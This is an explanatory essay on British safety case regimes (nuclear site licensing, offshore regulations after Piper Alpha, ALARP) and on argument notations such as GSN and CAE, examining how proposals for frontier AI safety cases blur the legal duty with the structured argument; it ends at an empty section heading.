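# Safety case regimes and safety argument notations, and their confusion in writing on AI

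## Two meanings of "safety case"

A safety case is a documented case that a facility, activity or system is safe enough. Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades, and since 2024 a number of researchers have proposed them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines them as reports that make a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In the next sentence, it describes them as "already common" in industries including aviation and nuclear power.

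That sentence can mean either that people in the nuclear industry commonly write structured arguments for the safety of their plants, or that a nuclear operator must by law hold an adequate safety case, under a regulator who can stop the work. Both are true of a British power station, but another industry can adopt the practice without the legal regime. An AI company can start writing structured arguments on its own initiative, while only a legislature can give a regulator the power to refuse.

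### Duty, document, argument, notation

The term "safety case" can refer to four things: a legal duty that a regulator enforces, the document that the operator submits, the argument in that document, and the notation used to draw the argument.

British offshore law requires a safety case but no particular notation. Under regulation 17 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, as they came into force that July, an operator may not run a production platform until it has written a safety case, sent it to the authorities and obtained their acceptance. "Safety case" here means a document containing listed particulars. Regulation 16 adds that these must be sufficient to demonstrate, among other things, that the management system is adequate and that the company has identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident. Demonstrating this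 requires reasoning, but neither the definition nor regulation 16 contains the word "argument" or any rule about diagrams.

Nuclear practice is more explicit about reasoning. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors published in June 2026, gives the example of a claim that the fuel will retain its fission products during normal operation and anticipated faults. The evidence might be engineering calculations, test results or operating experience, and the argument is whatever connects these to the claim. Inspectors "should not insist upon the use of any specific approach or notation", so the operator can present all this in whatever form it chooses, including plain prose.

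Much of a nuclear safety case is technical and operating information rather than argument. In the typical hierarchy that ONR describes, an overall safety report sits at the top. Below it are reports on design, construction and operation, which cover the operating rules, maintenance schedule, training and emergency arrangements. Analysis reports, experimental data and records are at the bottom. Staff use this material to run the plant within its limits. ONR uses the term both ways in consecutive sentences, first defining a safety case as a structured argument and then applying the name to all of the documentation, so the ambiguity did not originate with AI researchers.

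The notations can be used just as well where no law requires a safety case. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, are two ways of showing what each claim in an argument rests on. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer CAE templates for AI and try them on a system that evaluates tenders for a government. They also propose an official validator and a shared registry of approved cases, but whether the templates work does not depend on either.

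An argument drawn in a notation can also have faults of its own. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to a CAE diagram in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The objection is serious, but it concerns how the argument was built and has no bearing on whether anyone had a duty to submit one.

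The clearest difference between safety cases and the notations is their age. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, trace the explicit practice of developing safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, but place its "conceptual basis" in the 1990s. In that decade, researchers at York and Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 work on informal logic to make structured argument an explicit and central part of the safety case. On this account, the nuclear industry had been producing safety cases for about four decades before either notation existed.

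Specialists have noticed this confusion but do not always avoid it. Habli and his co-authors list among the field's known weaknesses the complexity of the concept (a safety case is not the same as a safety case report) and differing interpretations of it. Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments, then say that the nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. On Habli's earlier account, structured argument became central well after that date. Tim Kelly, an engineer whose work at York did much to establish GSN, gives a similar history. *Safety Cases* (2011), a set of his lecture slides, begins with the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. This is a fair history of why people wanted safety cases, but a newcomer could easily conclude that the diagrams and the laws were introduced at the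 same time.

### Who must show what, and to whom

Regulation can be prescriptive, laying down the measure that a company must take, or goal-based, setting the result and leaving the company to choose and justify the means. The 2015 offshore Regulations contain both kinds:

- **Prescriptive:** the operator of a production platform must send in its safety case at least six months before operation begins, unless the authorities allow a shorter period.
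- **Goal-based:** a well operator must have a scheme for ensuring that, so far as is reasonably practicable, no fluid can escape from the well unplanned.

The mixture is deliberate. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for the British government in the 1990s, notes that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended both. His *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011) responds to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who had called the requirement to produce a safety case itself prescriptive. Wilkinson agrees only in "a narrow, academic sense". He seems right that, although the law requires the document and dictates which topics it must cover, the company chooses its safety measures and how to argue for them, subject to the regulator's scrutiny.

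Goal-based rules also explain why a legal document should contain an argument. If the law fixes the thickness of a wall, an inspector can simply measure it, but if the law requires only that the risk be low enough, somebody has to explain why this wall, in this plant, makes it so. In *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003) write that the document's prime purpose under a goal-setting regime is to demonstrate to the regulator that there are effective means of ensuring safe operation. The document the law requires therefore contains a safety argument, which is probably why the two meanings of the term are so easy to confuse.

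The **duty holder**, the company or individual legally required to control the risk, owes the explanation. For a platform producing oil, the duty holder is the operator, and for an offshore installation that does not produce, such as a mobile drilling rig, it is the owner. A duty holder can hire consultants to write the case and may call one of its managers the "safety case owner", but ONR makes clear that in the nuclear industry the legal responsibility stays with the duty holder.

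**Acceptance** is the regulator's formal decision that a submitted case meets the legal requirements. For example, a new platform may not take its first petroleum on board until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, and the Secretary of State have jointly accepted its safety case. Nuclear sites are controlled in a similar way through conditions attached to the site licence, some of which let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) hold up an activity until it consents.

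The duty holder must usually show that it has reduced the risk to a level **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP). The definition goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. The duty holder weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five members of staff from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously not.

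ALARP is a stricter test than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. HSE gives no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but the larger the initial risk, the further the costs can exceed the benefits before the company may reject the measure. Most cases require no calculation, because inspectors can compare the company's precautions with established good practice. When a technology is too new to have established good practice, they weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Either way, the duty holder must show that the risk is ALARP, and in the nuclear industry ONR expects it to do so in the safety case.

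### From site licences to frontier AI

The legal regimes and the notations grew up at different times and in different places:

- **1959:** Parliament passes the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act, two years after the Windscale reactor fire.
- **1960:** The Central Electricity Generating Board obtains a licence under the Act for the Ministry of Power's *Dungeness Nuclear Power Station* (1960) site.
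- **1965:** A new Nuclear Installations Act consolidates the licensing law.
- **1974:** The Health and Safety at Work Act makes "so far as is reasonably practicable" a general duty of employers.
- **1988:** Fire and explosions destroy Piper Alpha on 6 July and kill 167 people.
- **1992:** Offshore safety case regulations follow the first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, which Thompson and Taylor (2018) quote in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*
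- **1998:** Robin Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard publish CAE.
- **1999:** Kelly, at York, sets out detailed methods for building, reusing and maintaining safety arguments.
- **2004–5:** Outside contractors prepare a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, an exercise that yielded "a large amount of paper", in the words of Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the later loss of one.
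- **2006:** The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* come into force on 6 April and succeed those of 1992.
- **2007:** The Ministry of Defence issues the text that Buhl and colleagues later cite for their definition, a structured argument with evidence behind it.
- **2015:** The current family of offshore regulations comes into force and carries out a European directive adopted after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.
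- **2024:** Joshua Clymer and colleagues, and then Buhl and colleagues, propose safety cases for frontier AI.

The definition Buhl and colleagues use thus comes from defence, though they first point to nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. That is acceptable, as ONR's current definition is almost word for word the same. But using the definition leaves unclear which parts of nuclear practice are meant to be adopted with it.

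### What could hang on the difference

Feakins and colleagues summarise the reasoning of the AI proposals as a short inference. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases, and these industries offer useful techniques that people can translate to frontier AI, so developers should use safety cases for frontier AI. They add that if no relevant technique transfers, the premise no longer supports the conclusion. They mostly mean safety engineering techniques, such as identifying hazards early and keeping the case up to date from the start of development to the end of a system's life. The same condition can be applied to the legal side. "Used safety cases" may mean that engineers wrote arguments, or that regulators demanded documents and sometimes refused them, and the inference holds only if the phrase has the same meaning throughout.

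Some conclusions hold under either meaning of "safety case". Buhl and colleagues hold that an explicit argument helps developers and outside reviewers find gaps in a risk assessment, and if this is true, it does not depend on having a regulator. But a regulator does matter to the inference that AI will be safer because companies write the kind of documents that nuclear operators write. Leveson had warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Wilkinson replied that this is exactly why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge from the regulator. A company that adopts the argument without the challenge therefore lacks what Wilkinson saw as the remedy.

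Loose wording alone is weak evidence of confusion. Buhl and colleagues treat company self-regulation and government regulation separately, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Lee and colleagues' account of older practice is more doubtful. They describe safety cases in aerospace, rail and nuclear power as typically deductive hierarchies, with a top-level claim split into smaller ones, and contrast this with the unpredictability of AI. According to ONR's guide, claims are arranged in a hierarchy only "in some cases". If the guide describes nuclear practice more accurately, the contrast is somewhat weaker, though it is still hard to predict what an AI model will do.

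The questions are whether the writing on frontier AI treats the legal regime and the structured argument as one practice and, where it does, whether any of its conclusions would fail if the two were kept apart.

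## Nuclear site licensing in Britain

In October 1957, one of the two reactors that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The fire released radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities banned the sale of local milk. Two years later Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act, which forbade companies to run a reactor without a licence and required them to insure against harm to others from an accident. The Act did not cover Windscale, because it exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran the site.

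The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated these rules and is still the basis of the regime. Section 1 made it a crime to use a site for a reactor without a licence. The original penalty in the lower courts was a fine of up to £100 or prison. Section 4 required the minister to attach to each licence whatever conditions seemed necessary or desirable for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now sets these conditions.

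It is unclear when official documents began to call an operator's safety documentation a "safety case". Feakins and colleagues' date of 1965 is the year of the consolidating Act, but the duty to produce a safety case comes from the licence conditions, which the regulator can change without going back to Parliament. Under the Act, ministers could demand such a document, but this is not evidence that anyone was yet demanding one under that name.

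### The licence and its conditions

A company that wants to build a reactor applies to ONR for a nuclear site licence. At this stage ONR looks mainly at the company and the site. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the applicant needs enough qualified staff of its own to understand the design and to judge its contractors' work. It may also have to spend a trial period working as if the licence were in force. It must show that the site is suitable, but it does not yet need the pre-construction safety report, which is the safety case for building the plant. The Chief Nuclear Inspector can refuse the application, with written reasons. The company has no statutory right of appeal, though it can ask a court to review ONR's decision.

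Every licence normally carries the same 36 conditions. Most of them set goals and, as ONR tells its inspectors, leave the specifics to the duty holder. Four matter most for the safety case. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) gives their full text, which comes down to this:

| Condition | What the licensee must do | What ONR can do |
|---|---|---|
| 14: Safety documentation | Have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design to decommissioning | Demand copies, and require its approval for the arrangements |
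| 15: Periodic review | Have adequate arrangements for reviewing and reassessing its safety cases | Order a review and set its timing and subject |
| 22: Modification or experiment | Control any change to existing plant or processes that may affect safety | Require its consent before the work starts or moves to the next stage, and order a halt |
| 23: Operating rules | Produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and identify the necessary limits | Require its approval for the resulting rules |

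Condition 1 defines the safety case as the document or documents that the licensee produces under condition 14. Like the offshore definition, it does not mention argument. But condition 23 requires the case to demonstrate that the operation is safe, which takes reasoning, and to be "adequate", which leaves inspectors room for judgement. Condition 1 also counts a change to a safety case as a modification, so the licensee must control it as it would a change to the plant. If the plant no longer matches its safety case, the licensee cannot rewrite the case to fit without that control.

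ONR controls the most important steps through **hold points**, which the company may not pass without ONR's permission. On a new plant, these typically come before the company pours the first concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, before fuel arrives, and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. At each hold point, the company usually submits a safety case for the next stage. For other steps, it relies on its own internal approvals.

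The nuclear regime is more selective than the offshore one, under which no production platform may operate until the authorities have accepted its safety case. A nuclear operator must have an adequate safety case for every operation that may affect safety, but ONR chooses which activities need its consent. Even for those activities, its inspectors examine only samples of the safety case, concentrating on the greatest risks. British regulators can reject safety cases in both industries, but this does not mean that ONR has read and accepted every page of a nuclear one.

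Breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence, according to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* by HSE, which regulated nuclear sites before ONR. Without waiting for a prosecution, ONR can use condition 31 to order the licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process, and the licensee may not restart it without ONR's consent. Directors and managers can themselves be prosecuted if their neglect results in a health and safety offence.

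The duty lasts as long as the plant does. Condition 15 sets no interval for reviews, but ONR does not expect more than ten years between them without a robust justification. In each review, the operator compares the plant with current standards, checks how its components have aged, and looks ahead at least ten years. About a year after receiving the review, ONR normally confirms its view and says what it intends to do. If the operator cannot justify running the plant for the whole next period, it must plan a safe shutdown and show that the risk is acceptable until then.

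### One modification, from proposal to permission

Suppose the operator of a power station wants to replace the pumps that cool the reactor after a shutdown with pumps of a different design. The example is invented, but the steps follow condition 22.

The company first classifies the change by its safety significance. A mistake here could put a dangerous change through the procedure meant for trivial ones. These pumps rank high because, without cooling, the fuel keeps heating up even after the chain reaction stops. The company then prepares documents to justify the change. It would have to show that the new pumps deliver enough water in every fault for which the existing safety case relies on them, and that the reactor will have enough cooling while engineers remove the old ones.

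The company's own nuclear safety committee may then challenge the proposal. Every licensee has such a committee, with at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the company's operations. ONR can require the company to refer the proposal to the committee, or the company can choose to. The committee only advises, but a company that intends to reject its advice must tell ONR and explain why.

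The company's procedures divide the work, where appropriate, into stages, such as installing one pump, testing it, and then replacing the rest. If ONR specifies that the work needs its consent, this creates a hold point that the company cannot pass without formal written consent. Before giving consent, ONR takes advice from its specialist inspectors, who assess the submission and may inspect the plant. A mechanical engineer might examine the pump tests while a fault analyst checks the assumptions about how much water the reactor needs. If they are not satisfied, ONR can withhold consent. It can also order the company to stop after the work has begun.

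If ONR does not specify a hold point, the company can approve the change under its own arrangements. Those arrangements may still give ONR a role in the decision. ONR calls this a "derived" power, as distinct from the "primary" powers written into the licence conditions.

Once the new pumps are running, the company still has to include them in the maintenance schedule, update the safety case to describe the plant as it now is, and retrain the operators if necessary. If the change affects an operating rule that ONR has approved, the company also needs ONR's approval to amend that rule.

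### What a nuclear safety case contains

The technical core of the case is **fault analysis**. Engineers work systematically through what could go wrong, including equipment failures, human errors and external hazards, and ask what would happen if nothing intervened. They usually collect the results in a table called a fault schedule. For each initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, the schedule gives its expected frequency, its consequences without protection, the safety functions the plant must then perform, and the equipment or human actions that will perform them. These safety functions include controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the fuel and containing radioactive material. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), long known in the industry as NS-TAST-GD-051, sets out these minimum contents for the schedule.

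**Engineering substantiation** is the evidence, from design codes, calculations, tests and operating experience, that each component can do what the analysis assumes, in the conditions it would meet, for as long as the plant needs it. It is needed because the fault schedule may assign the cooling function to a pump, for example, without showing that the pump will work. The case must also show defence in depth, meaning several levels of protection, as independent of one another as practicable, so that if one fails the next can compensate.

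**Probabilistic assessment** combines the frequency of faults with the chance that protection fails. If a fault occurs once in 100 years on average, and the system that protects against it fails once in every 1,000 demands, both should happen together about once in 100,000 years. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a flood could cause the fault and also disable the protection, the true frequency would be much higher, which is one reason engineers also have to show defence in depth. ONR's current guide lists, among the symptoms of a poor safety case, using probabilistic analysis to justify doing nothing without acknowledging the analysis's uncertainties.

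ONR is revising its own numerical benchmarks for radiation doses and accident risks. In July 2026, it proposed raising from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts the level below which it would not normally examine the yearly dose of a person outside the site (ONR, 2026). Under the proposal, inspectors should not press for further improvements once a plant meets these levels. The levels are not targets for the operator, who must still show that the risk is ALARP.

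Finally, the analysis yields **operating limits**. If the fault analysis assumes that two pumps are available, an operating rule might forbid running the reactor with only one. Condition 23 requires the operator to comply with such rules at all times, and condition 24 requires written instructions that put them into practice. When "safety case" means only an argument, it is easy to miss that the case also governs how the plant is run. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, points out that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe. Staff also have to carry out what it requires.

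### Claims, arguments and evidence in the regulator's guidance

The guidance that inspectors use to judge a safety case makes the regime less separate from the argument notations than it has looked so far.

Its main text is a set of principles, *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which ONR revised after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Inspectors' guidance still cited the 2014 edition in June 2026. The principles define a safety case as a logical and hierarchical set of documents that describes the risks and the reasonably practicable measures against them. They add that the case clearly sets out "the trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence". The training slides *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* quote that sentence from the original 2014 edition, so the wording was in the principles by 2014 at the latest. Adelard had published CAE in 1998.

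A 2019 revision of the inspectors' guide expanded its explanation of the three terms and added an appendix with an example structure. The 2022 issue said that safety cases should work from the top down, breaking high-level claims into claims about plant, equipment and people. It added that if the documents offered only arguments and evidence, without clear overall claims, it might not be appropriate to assess the case until the operator had supplied them. Lee and colleagues' description of nuclear safety cases as hierarchies of claims therefore fits the older guide better than the current one.

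ONR replaced that guide in June 2026 with *Safety cases*, which also covers periodic reviews. The new guide's definition of a safety case begins with the structured argument, whereas the old one began with the totality of the documentation. The draft principles make the same change, and ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026. ONR says that the new guide makes no fundamental change to the standards it expects, so this is probably a change of emphasis. Even so, ONR's definition has only recently come to resemble the one that AI researchers took from British defence. When the first proposals for AI safety cases appeared in 2024, ONR's guide still defined a safety case as documentation.

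None of these texts requires a notation. The 2022 guide said that some companies chose to set out their claims explicitly, in what it called a CAE approach, but that ONR did not prescribe how to present them. The 2026 guide drops the appendix with the example structure and reprints a warning from Kelly that elaborate GSN or CAE diagrams can impress people so much that they become overconfident.

The principles and guides are not law, and ONR says that they are neither intended nor sufficient as standards for designing or operating a plant. An operator can propose a different approach if it leads to equivalent safety. Yet the licence requires an adequate safety case, and inspectors use this guidance to judge what is adequate. A company that submitted sound calculations, but no reasoning that an inspector could follow from claim to evidence, would risk failing to meet a legal duty. Structured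 arguments therefore have some indirect legal force in British nuclear regulation, but the diagrams used to present them have none. A modern British nuclear safety case can correctly be described as a structured argument, but the argument is only part of the regulatory regime.

Buhl and colleagues' remark that safety cases are already common in nuclear power is accurate for Britain, but it covers the United States only if a safety analysis report counts as a safety case. The companies that run the existing American reactors obtained their licences by submitting such reports to the federal regulator, under rules that fix many of the technical criteria. One rule limits the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in an accident that drains the reactor's coolant. The reports contain a great deal of analysis and reasoning, but much of it shows that the design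 meets the regulator's criteria. A British operator must also argue that it could not reasonably do more. The 2022 guide acknowledged that the British approach differs from many regimes overseas and said that anyone who started from the international format for a safety analysis report should develop it further for British use.

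## Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On the night of 6 July 1988, fuel leaked from its pipework and exploded. The public inquiry found that the most likely cause was that the crew had started a pump without knowing that contractors had removed a safety valve during the day. The platform had a permit system to prevent such misunderstandings, but people had not been following it properly. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the explosion started an oil fire, which burned through a pipe carrying gas from a neighbouring platform after 20 minutes. The escaping gas fed a huge jet of flame. Smoke cut off the lifeboats and trapped most of the crew in the accommodation block. The disaster killed 165 people from the platform and two rescuers.

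### What Cullen recommended

The government set up the inquiry under Lord Cullen a week later. The Energy Secretary told the House of Commons on 12 November 1990 that he was publishing Cullen's report (Hansard, 1990). The government accepted all of its recommendations at once.

Cullen's central proposal was that every operator should prepare a safety case for each installation and have it accepted by the regulator. Barrell (1992) ran the Offshore Safety Division, the new part of HSE that had to put the report into practice. He explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that officials hoped preparing a safety case would make managers at every level analyse the installation and understand its risks. He did not see the safety case as "simply or even primarily" a way for the regulator to monitor the industry. Cullen had put the main responsibility for safety on the operators, because only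 they could run an effective system for managing it on their own platforms.

The case had to cover the installation as a whole, including how one activity might affect another. On Piper Alpha, a misunderstanding about maintenance led to a leak, the fire from the leak reached another platform's gas, and the smoke reached the place where people had gone for shelter. An inspector who looked at the pump, the pipeline and the accommodation separately could easily have missed how a failure in one would spread to the next.

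Before Piper Alpha, nuclear operators already wrote safety cases under their site licences, and large chemical plants on land sent HSE written safety reports. The chemical rules grew out of two accidents in the 1970s: an explosion at Flixborough, in eastern England, which killed 28 workers, and a release of dioxin at Seveso, in Italy. Britain implemented the resulting European directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH), which did not apply offshore.

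An offshore safety case would have to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate, whereas a CIMAH report only had to give certain information. HSE would also have to accept the offshore safety case. Barrell responded to the complaint that acceptance went further than the rules on land by saying that it would be inconsistent to require a demonstration and then not decide whether it had succeeded. He added that offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they were isolated and an accident could escalate quickly.

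A single regulator was to decide whether to accept each safety case. The Departments of Energy and Transport had shared responsibility for offshore safety until April 1991, when it passed to Barrell's division. The division needed people who could judge the cases, so it grew from about 100 staff to 226 in its first year and planned to reach about 400 by 1994. The government promised to raise the budget for this work from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95.

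Cullen also wanted each operator to have a safety management system, meaning an organised way of setting safety standards, assigning responsibility for them, checking performance and correcting what went wrong. Barrell called this the heart of the safety case. Auditors independent of line management would periodically examine the system, questioning the standards themselves as well as whether staff met them.

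Cullen thought safety would hardly improve without the informed commitment of the people working offshore, so operators had to consult safety representatives when preparing a safety case. The representatives also gained the right to see the case and to receive a written summary. A separate Act made it unfair dismissal to fire someone for doing the job of a safety representative.

### The 1992 Regulations, step by step

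*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force on 31 May 1993. The operator of a fixed platform had to submit a safety case for it. The operator was usually the company that the holder of the oil concession had appointed to run the platform. For a mobile installation, such as a drilling rig, the owner had to submit the safety case.

A fixed platform needed several safety cases over its life, including one each for design, operation and abandonment. Two installations working together, such as a rig drilling beside a platform, needed a case for the combined operation. The duty holder had to submit each case well before the work began, which for abandonment meant at least six months before decommissioning. This gave HSE time to assess the case and discuss it with the company before anyone made an irreversible decision.

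The schedules to the 1992 Regulations listed the required particulars. For an operating platform there were 14 items, beginning with the operator's name and address. They included:

- scale diagrams of the structure and plant, and a plan of the location
- the largest number of people expected on board
- the equipment for controlling the wells
- any pipeline that could cause a major accident
- the means of detecting fire and gas, and of protecting people from them
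- a demonstration based on **quantitative risk assessment**, which uses the frequency and size of hazardous events to calculate risk
- any remedial work still to be done.

Several of these were direct responses to what happened on Piper Alpha. For example, the performance standards in the case had to cover the temporary refuge, a place where people can shelter while those in charge assess an emergency and organise an evacuation. Operators complained during the consultation that the proposed rules on refuges suited only large platforms. Barrell replied that each company could decide what its own installation needed if it made a convincing case. He denied that this left everything open to negotiation, and said there would still be minimum standards.

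HSE then assessed the case. The 1992 Regulations defined acceptance as HSE notifying the sender that it was satisfied with "the case for health and safety made out in the safety case". In that phrase, the safety case is the document, and the case for health and safety is what the document has to establish. The drafters had therefore distinguished the document from the argument before either GSN or CAE was in general use. The 2005 Regulations do not repeat the definition.

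An installation could not operate unless HSE had accepted its safety case. Platforms and rigs already operating had until 30 November 1995 to obtain acceptance, and until then HSE could discuss a deficient case with the company and ask for a better one. After that date, operating without an accepted case was a criminal offence.

Once HSE had accepted a case, regulation 10 of the 1992 Regulations also required the operator or owner to ensure that people followed the health and safety procedures in it. If the case described a permit system for maintenance, ignoring the permits could be a crime even if no accident resulted. A company had a defence if following the procedure would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise the case. It also had a defence if somebody else's failure to cooperate had caused the breach and the company had taken all reasonable precautions.

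The duty holder also had to revise the installation's safety case when circumstances changed, obtain HSE's acceptance for material changes, and submit a new version at least every three years.

### Later changes, offshore and on the railways

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* kept acceptance for operating installations but reduced the number of separate cases. They also divided installations into production and non-production, in place of fixed and mobile. The main changes were these:

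| Matter | 1992 Regulations | 2005 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a new production platform | A design safety case | An earlier notification, on which HSE comments but which it does not accept |
| Combined operations | A separate safety case | General information in each installation's case, and a notification at least 21 days before |
| End of a platform's life | A separate safety case | Revisions to the operating case, which HSE must accept before dismantling |
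| Regular review | A new version every three years | A thorough review within five years, with a summary for HSE |
| Major accident risks | Show that they are as low as is reasonably practicable | Show that measures to control them will comply with health and safety law |
| Quantitative risk assessment | Compulsory | Used where appropriate |

HSE maintained that the change in the test for major accident risks was not a relaxation, although it looks like one. Complying with the law still meant reducing risk so far as was reasonably practicable.

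HSE also gained clearer powers over cases it had already accepted. It could direct a duty holder to revise a case, giving reasons and at least 28 days. If the revision was not good enough, HSE could suspend the whole case, and the installation had to stop operating. The duty holder could appeal to the Secretary of State, but HSE's decision stood until the appeal was over.

The 2015 Regulations extended the regime to the environment. Under regulation 28, a duty holder must follow the procedures in its safety case that may affect the environment as well as those that may affect people's safety. HSE and the Secretary of State now decide together whether to accept a safety case, so Cullen's single regulator has become a partnership, currently called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. The 2015 Regulations cover the sea around Great Britain and the continental shelf. The 2005 Regulations still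 apply in internal waters such as estuaries, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*.

The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 extended the model to rail as the government prepared to split up and privatise British Rail. HSE accepted the safety case of Railtrack, which owned the track, and Railtrack accepted those of the train operators. New regulations in 2000 gave HSE the job of accepting the operators' safety cases as well. In 2006, the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations replaced these safety cases with safety certificates for train operators and safety authorisations for the companies that manage the track, both based on safety management systems.

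### Reforms that arrived together

The safety case was only one of the changes that followed Piper Alpha:

- **From 1988:** Oil companies modify existing platforms and change the design of new ones on their own initiative.
- **1989:** New regulations require emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. Others provide for elected safety representatives and safety committees.
- **1991:** HSE takes over offshore safety and begins to recruit many more inspectors.
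- **1992:** The Offshore Safety Act lets HSE enforce offshore safety law in its own right and prepares the way for goal-based rules. A second Act protects safety representatives from victimisation.
- **1993:** The safety case regulations come into force, with compulsory quantitative risk assessment and audited safety management systems.
- **1995:** Goal-based rules on fire, explosion and emergency response come into force, as do new rules on managing installations. The transitional period for existing installations ends.
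- **1996:** New rules cover the design and construction of installations and wells, and require independent checks on safety-critical equipment.

If fewer people died in offshore fires after 1995, the pipeline valves might explain some of the improvement, because they limit the gas that can feed a fire like the one on Piper Alpha, even on a platform with a poor safety case or none. Better-staffed inspection and a workforce that could report hazards without fear of dismissal might also explain some of it.

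The people who ran the companies cannot easily separate the causes either. For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers at Aberdeen University asked 21 companies what had influenced their safety management systems. Nine said the Regulations had influenced them directly, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Some managers found that having to show HSE that their systems were adequate had made them review what they already had. This is some evidence that setting out a case is useful, but the companies were doing so for a regulator that could stop them operating.

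### What "demonstrate" means

Regulation 12 of the 2005 Regulations gives a precise list of what the operator or owner has to show. The safety case must contain "sufficient particulars to demonstrate" that:

1. the management system is adequate to ensure that the company complies with health and safety law in matters within its control, and that it manages its contractors satisfactorily
2. the company has adequate arrangements for independent audits and for reporting on them
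3. it has identified all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident
4. it has evaluated all major accident risks, and has taken or will take measures to control them in line with the law.

The duty extends only to what a company could reasonably be expected to address when it submits the case. It covers future measures as well as existing ones, so a company can rely on work it has not yet finished. The regulation does not define "demonstrate" or set a level of proof.

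HSE issued its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* in March 2006 for its own assessors and for the industry. Under its 36 principles, different claims need different kinds of support. Much of the support for the management system is description, and a case that leaves out topics such as staff training, permits to work or incident investigation is unlikely to succeed. The company must also set criteria for how long the temporary refuge has to protect people and show that it will last that long, which will probably mean modelling fires and explosions. If safety depends on somebody closing a valve in an emergency, the company must show that a person could do this reliably under the conditions at the time.

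Showing that a further safety measure is not worth its cost can take some arithmetic. HSE then valued preventing one death at £1 million. To allow for gross disproportion, the offshore industry typically multiplied this by six, and HSE regarded six as the minimum for a cost-benefit analysis offshore. Take an invented example. A blast wall would cut the frequency of an explosion that kills 20 people from once in 1,000 years to once in 5,000 years, on a platform with 25 years left to run. The expected number of deaths that it prevents is

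20 × (0.001 − 0.0002) × 25 = 0.4.

At £6 million per death prevented, the company could use this calculation to reject the wall only if the wall cost at least £2.4 million. Without the multiplier, that threshold would be £400,000. HSE warned against relying on such calculations alone, because the frequencies are uncertain. If a calculation supported leaving out a measure but good practice or engineering judgement supported including it, the company had to explain its choice in detail.

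A safety case required reasoning, which HSE called "arguments". It had to present its main arguments "clearly and succinctly", with enough detail to make them convincing, and explain why the company chose its measures. The company could refer to other documents for further support, but everything essential had to be in the safety case itself.

HSE also wanted a "structured approach", by which it meant an orderly way of managing risk. The company identifies the hazards, evaluates the risks, considers what else it could do about them, decides which measures are reasonably practicable and plans how to carry them out. Someone who knows GSN or CAE could easily misread the phrase, because those notations display a main claim divided into smaller claims, with evidence attached to each one. The principles do not require the company to produce that kind of structure.

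HSE did not ask for the argument in graphical form either. The diagrams required by the 1992 schedules were scale drawings of the installation, and those required by the 2005 schedules for a production platform show its structure, plant, layout, pipelines and wells. None of the 36 principles mentions GSN, CAE or any other argument notation. An operator could use one, or could make its case in prose supported by tables, calculations and engineering drawings.

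## Goal Structuring Notation and Claims, Arguments, Evidence

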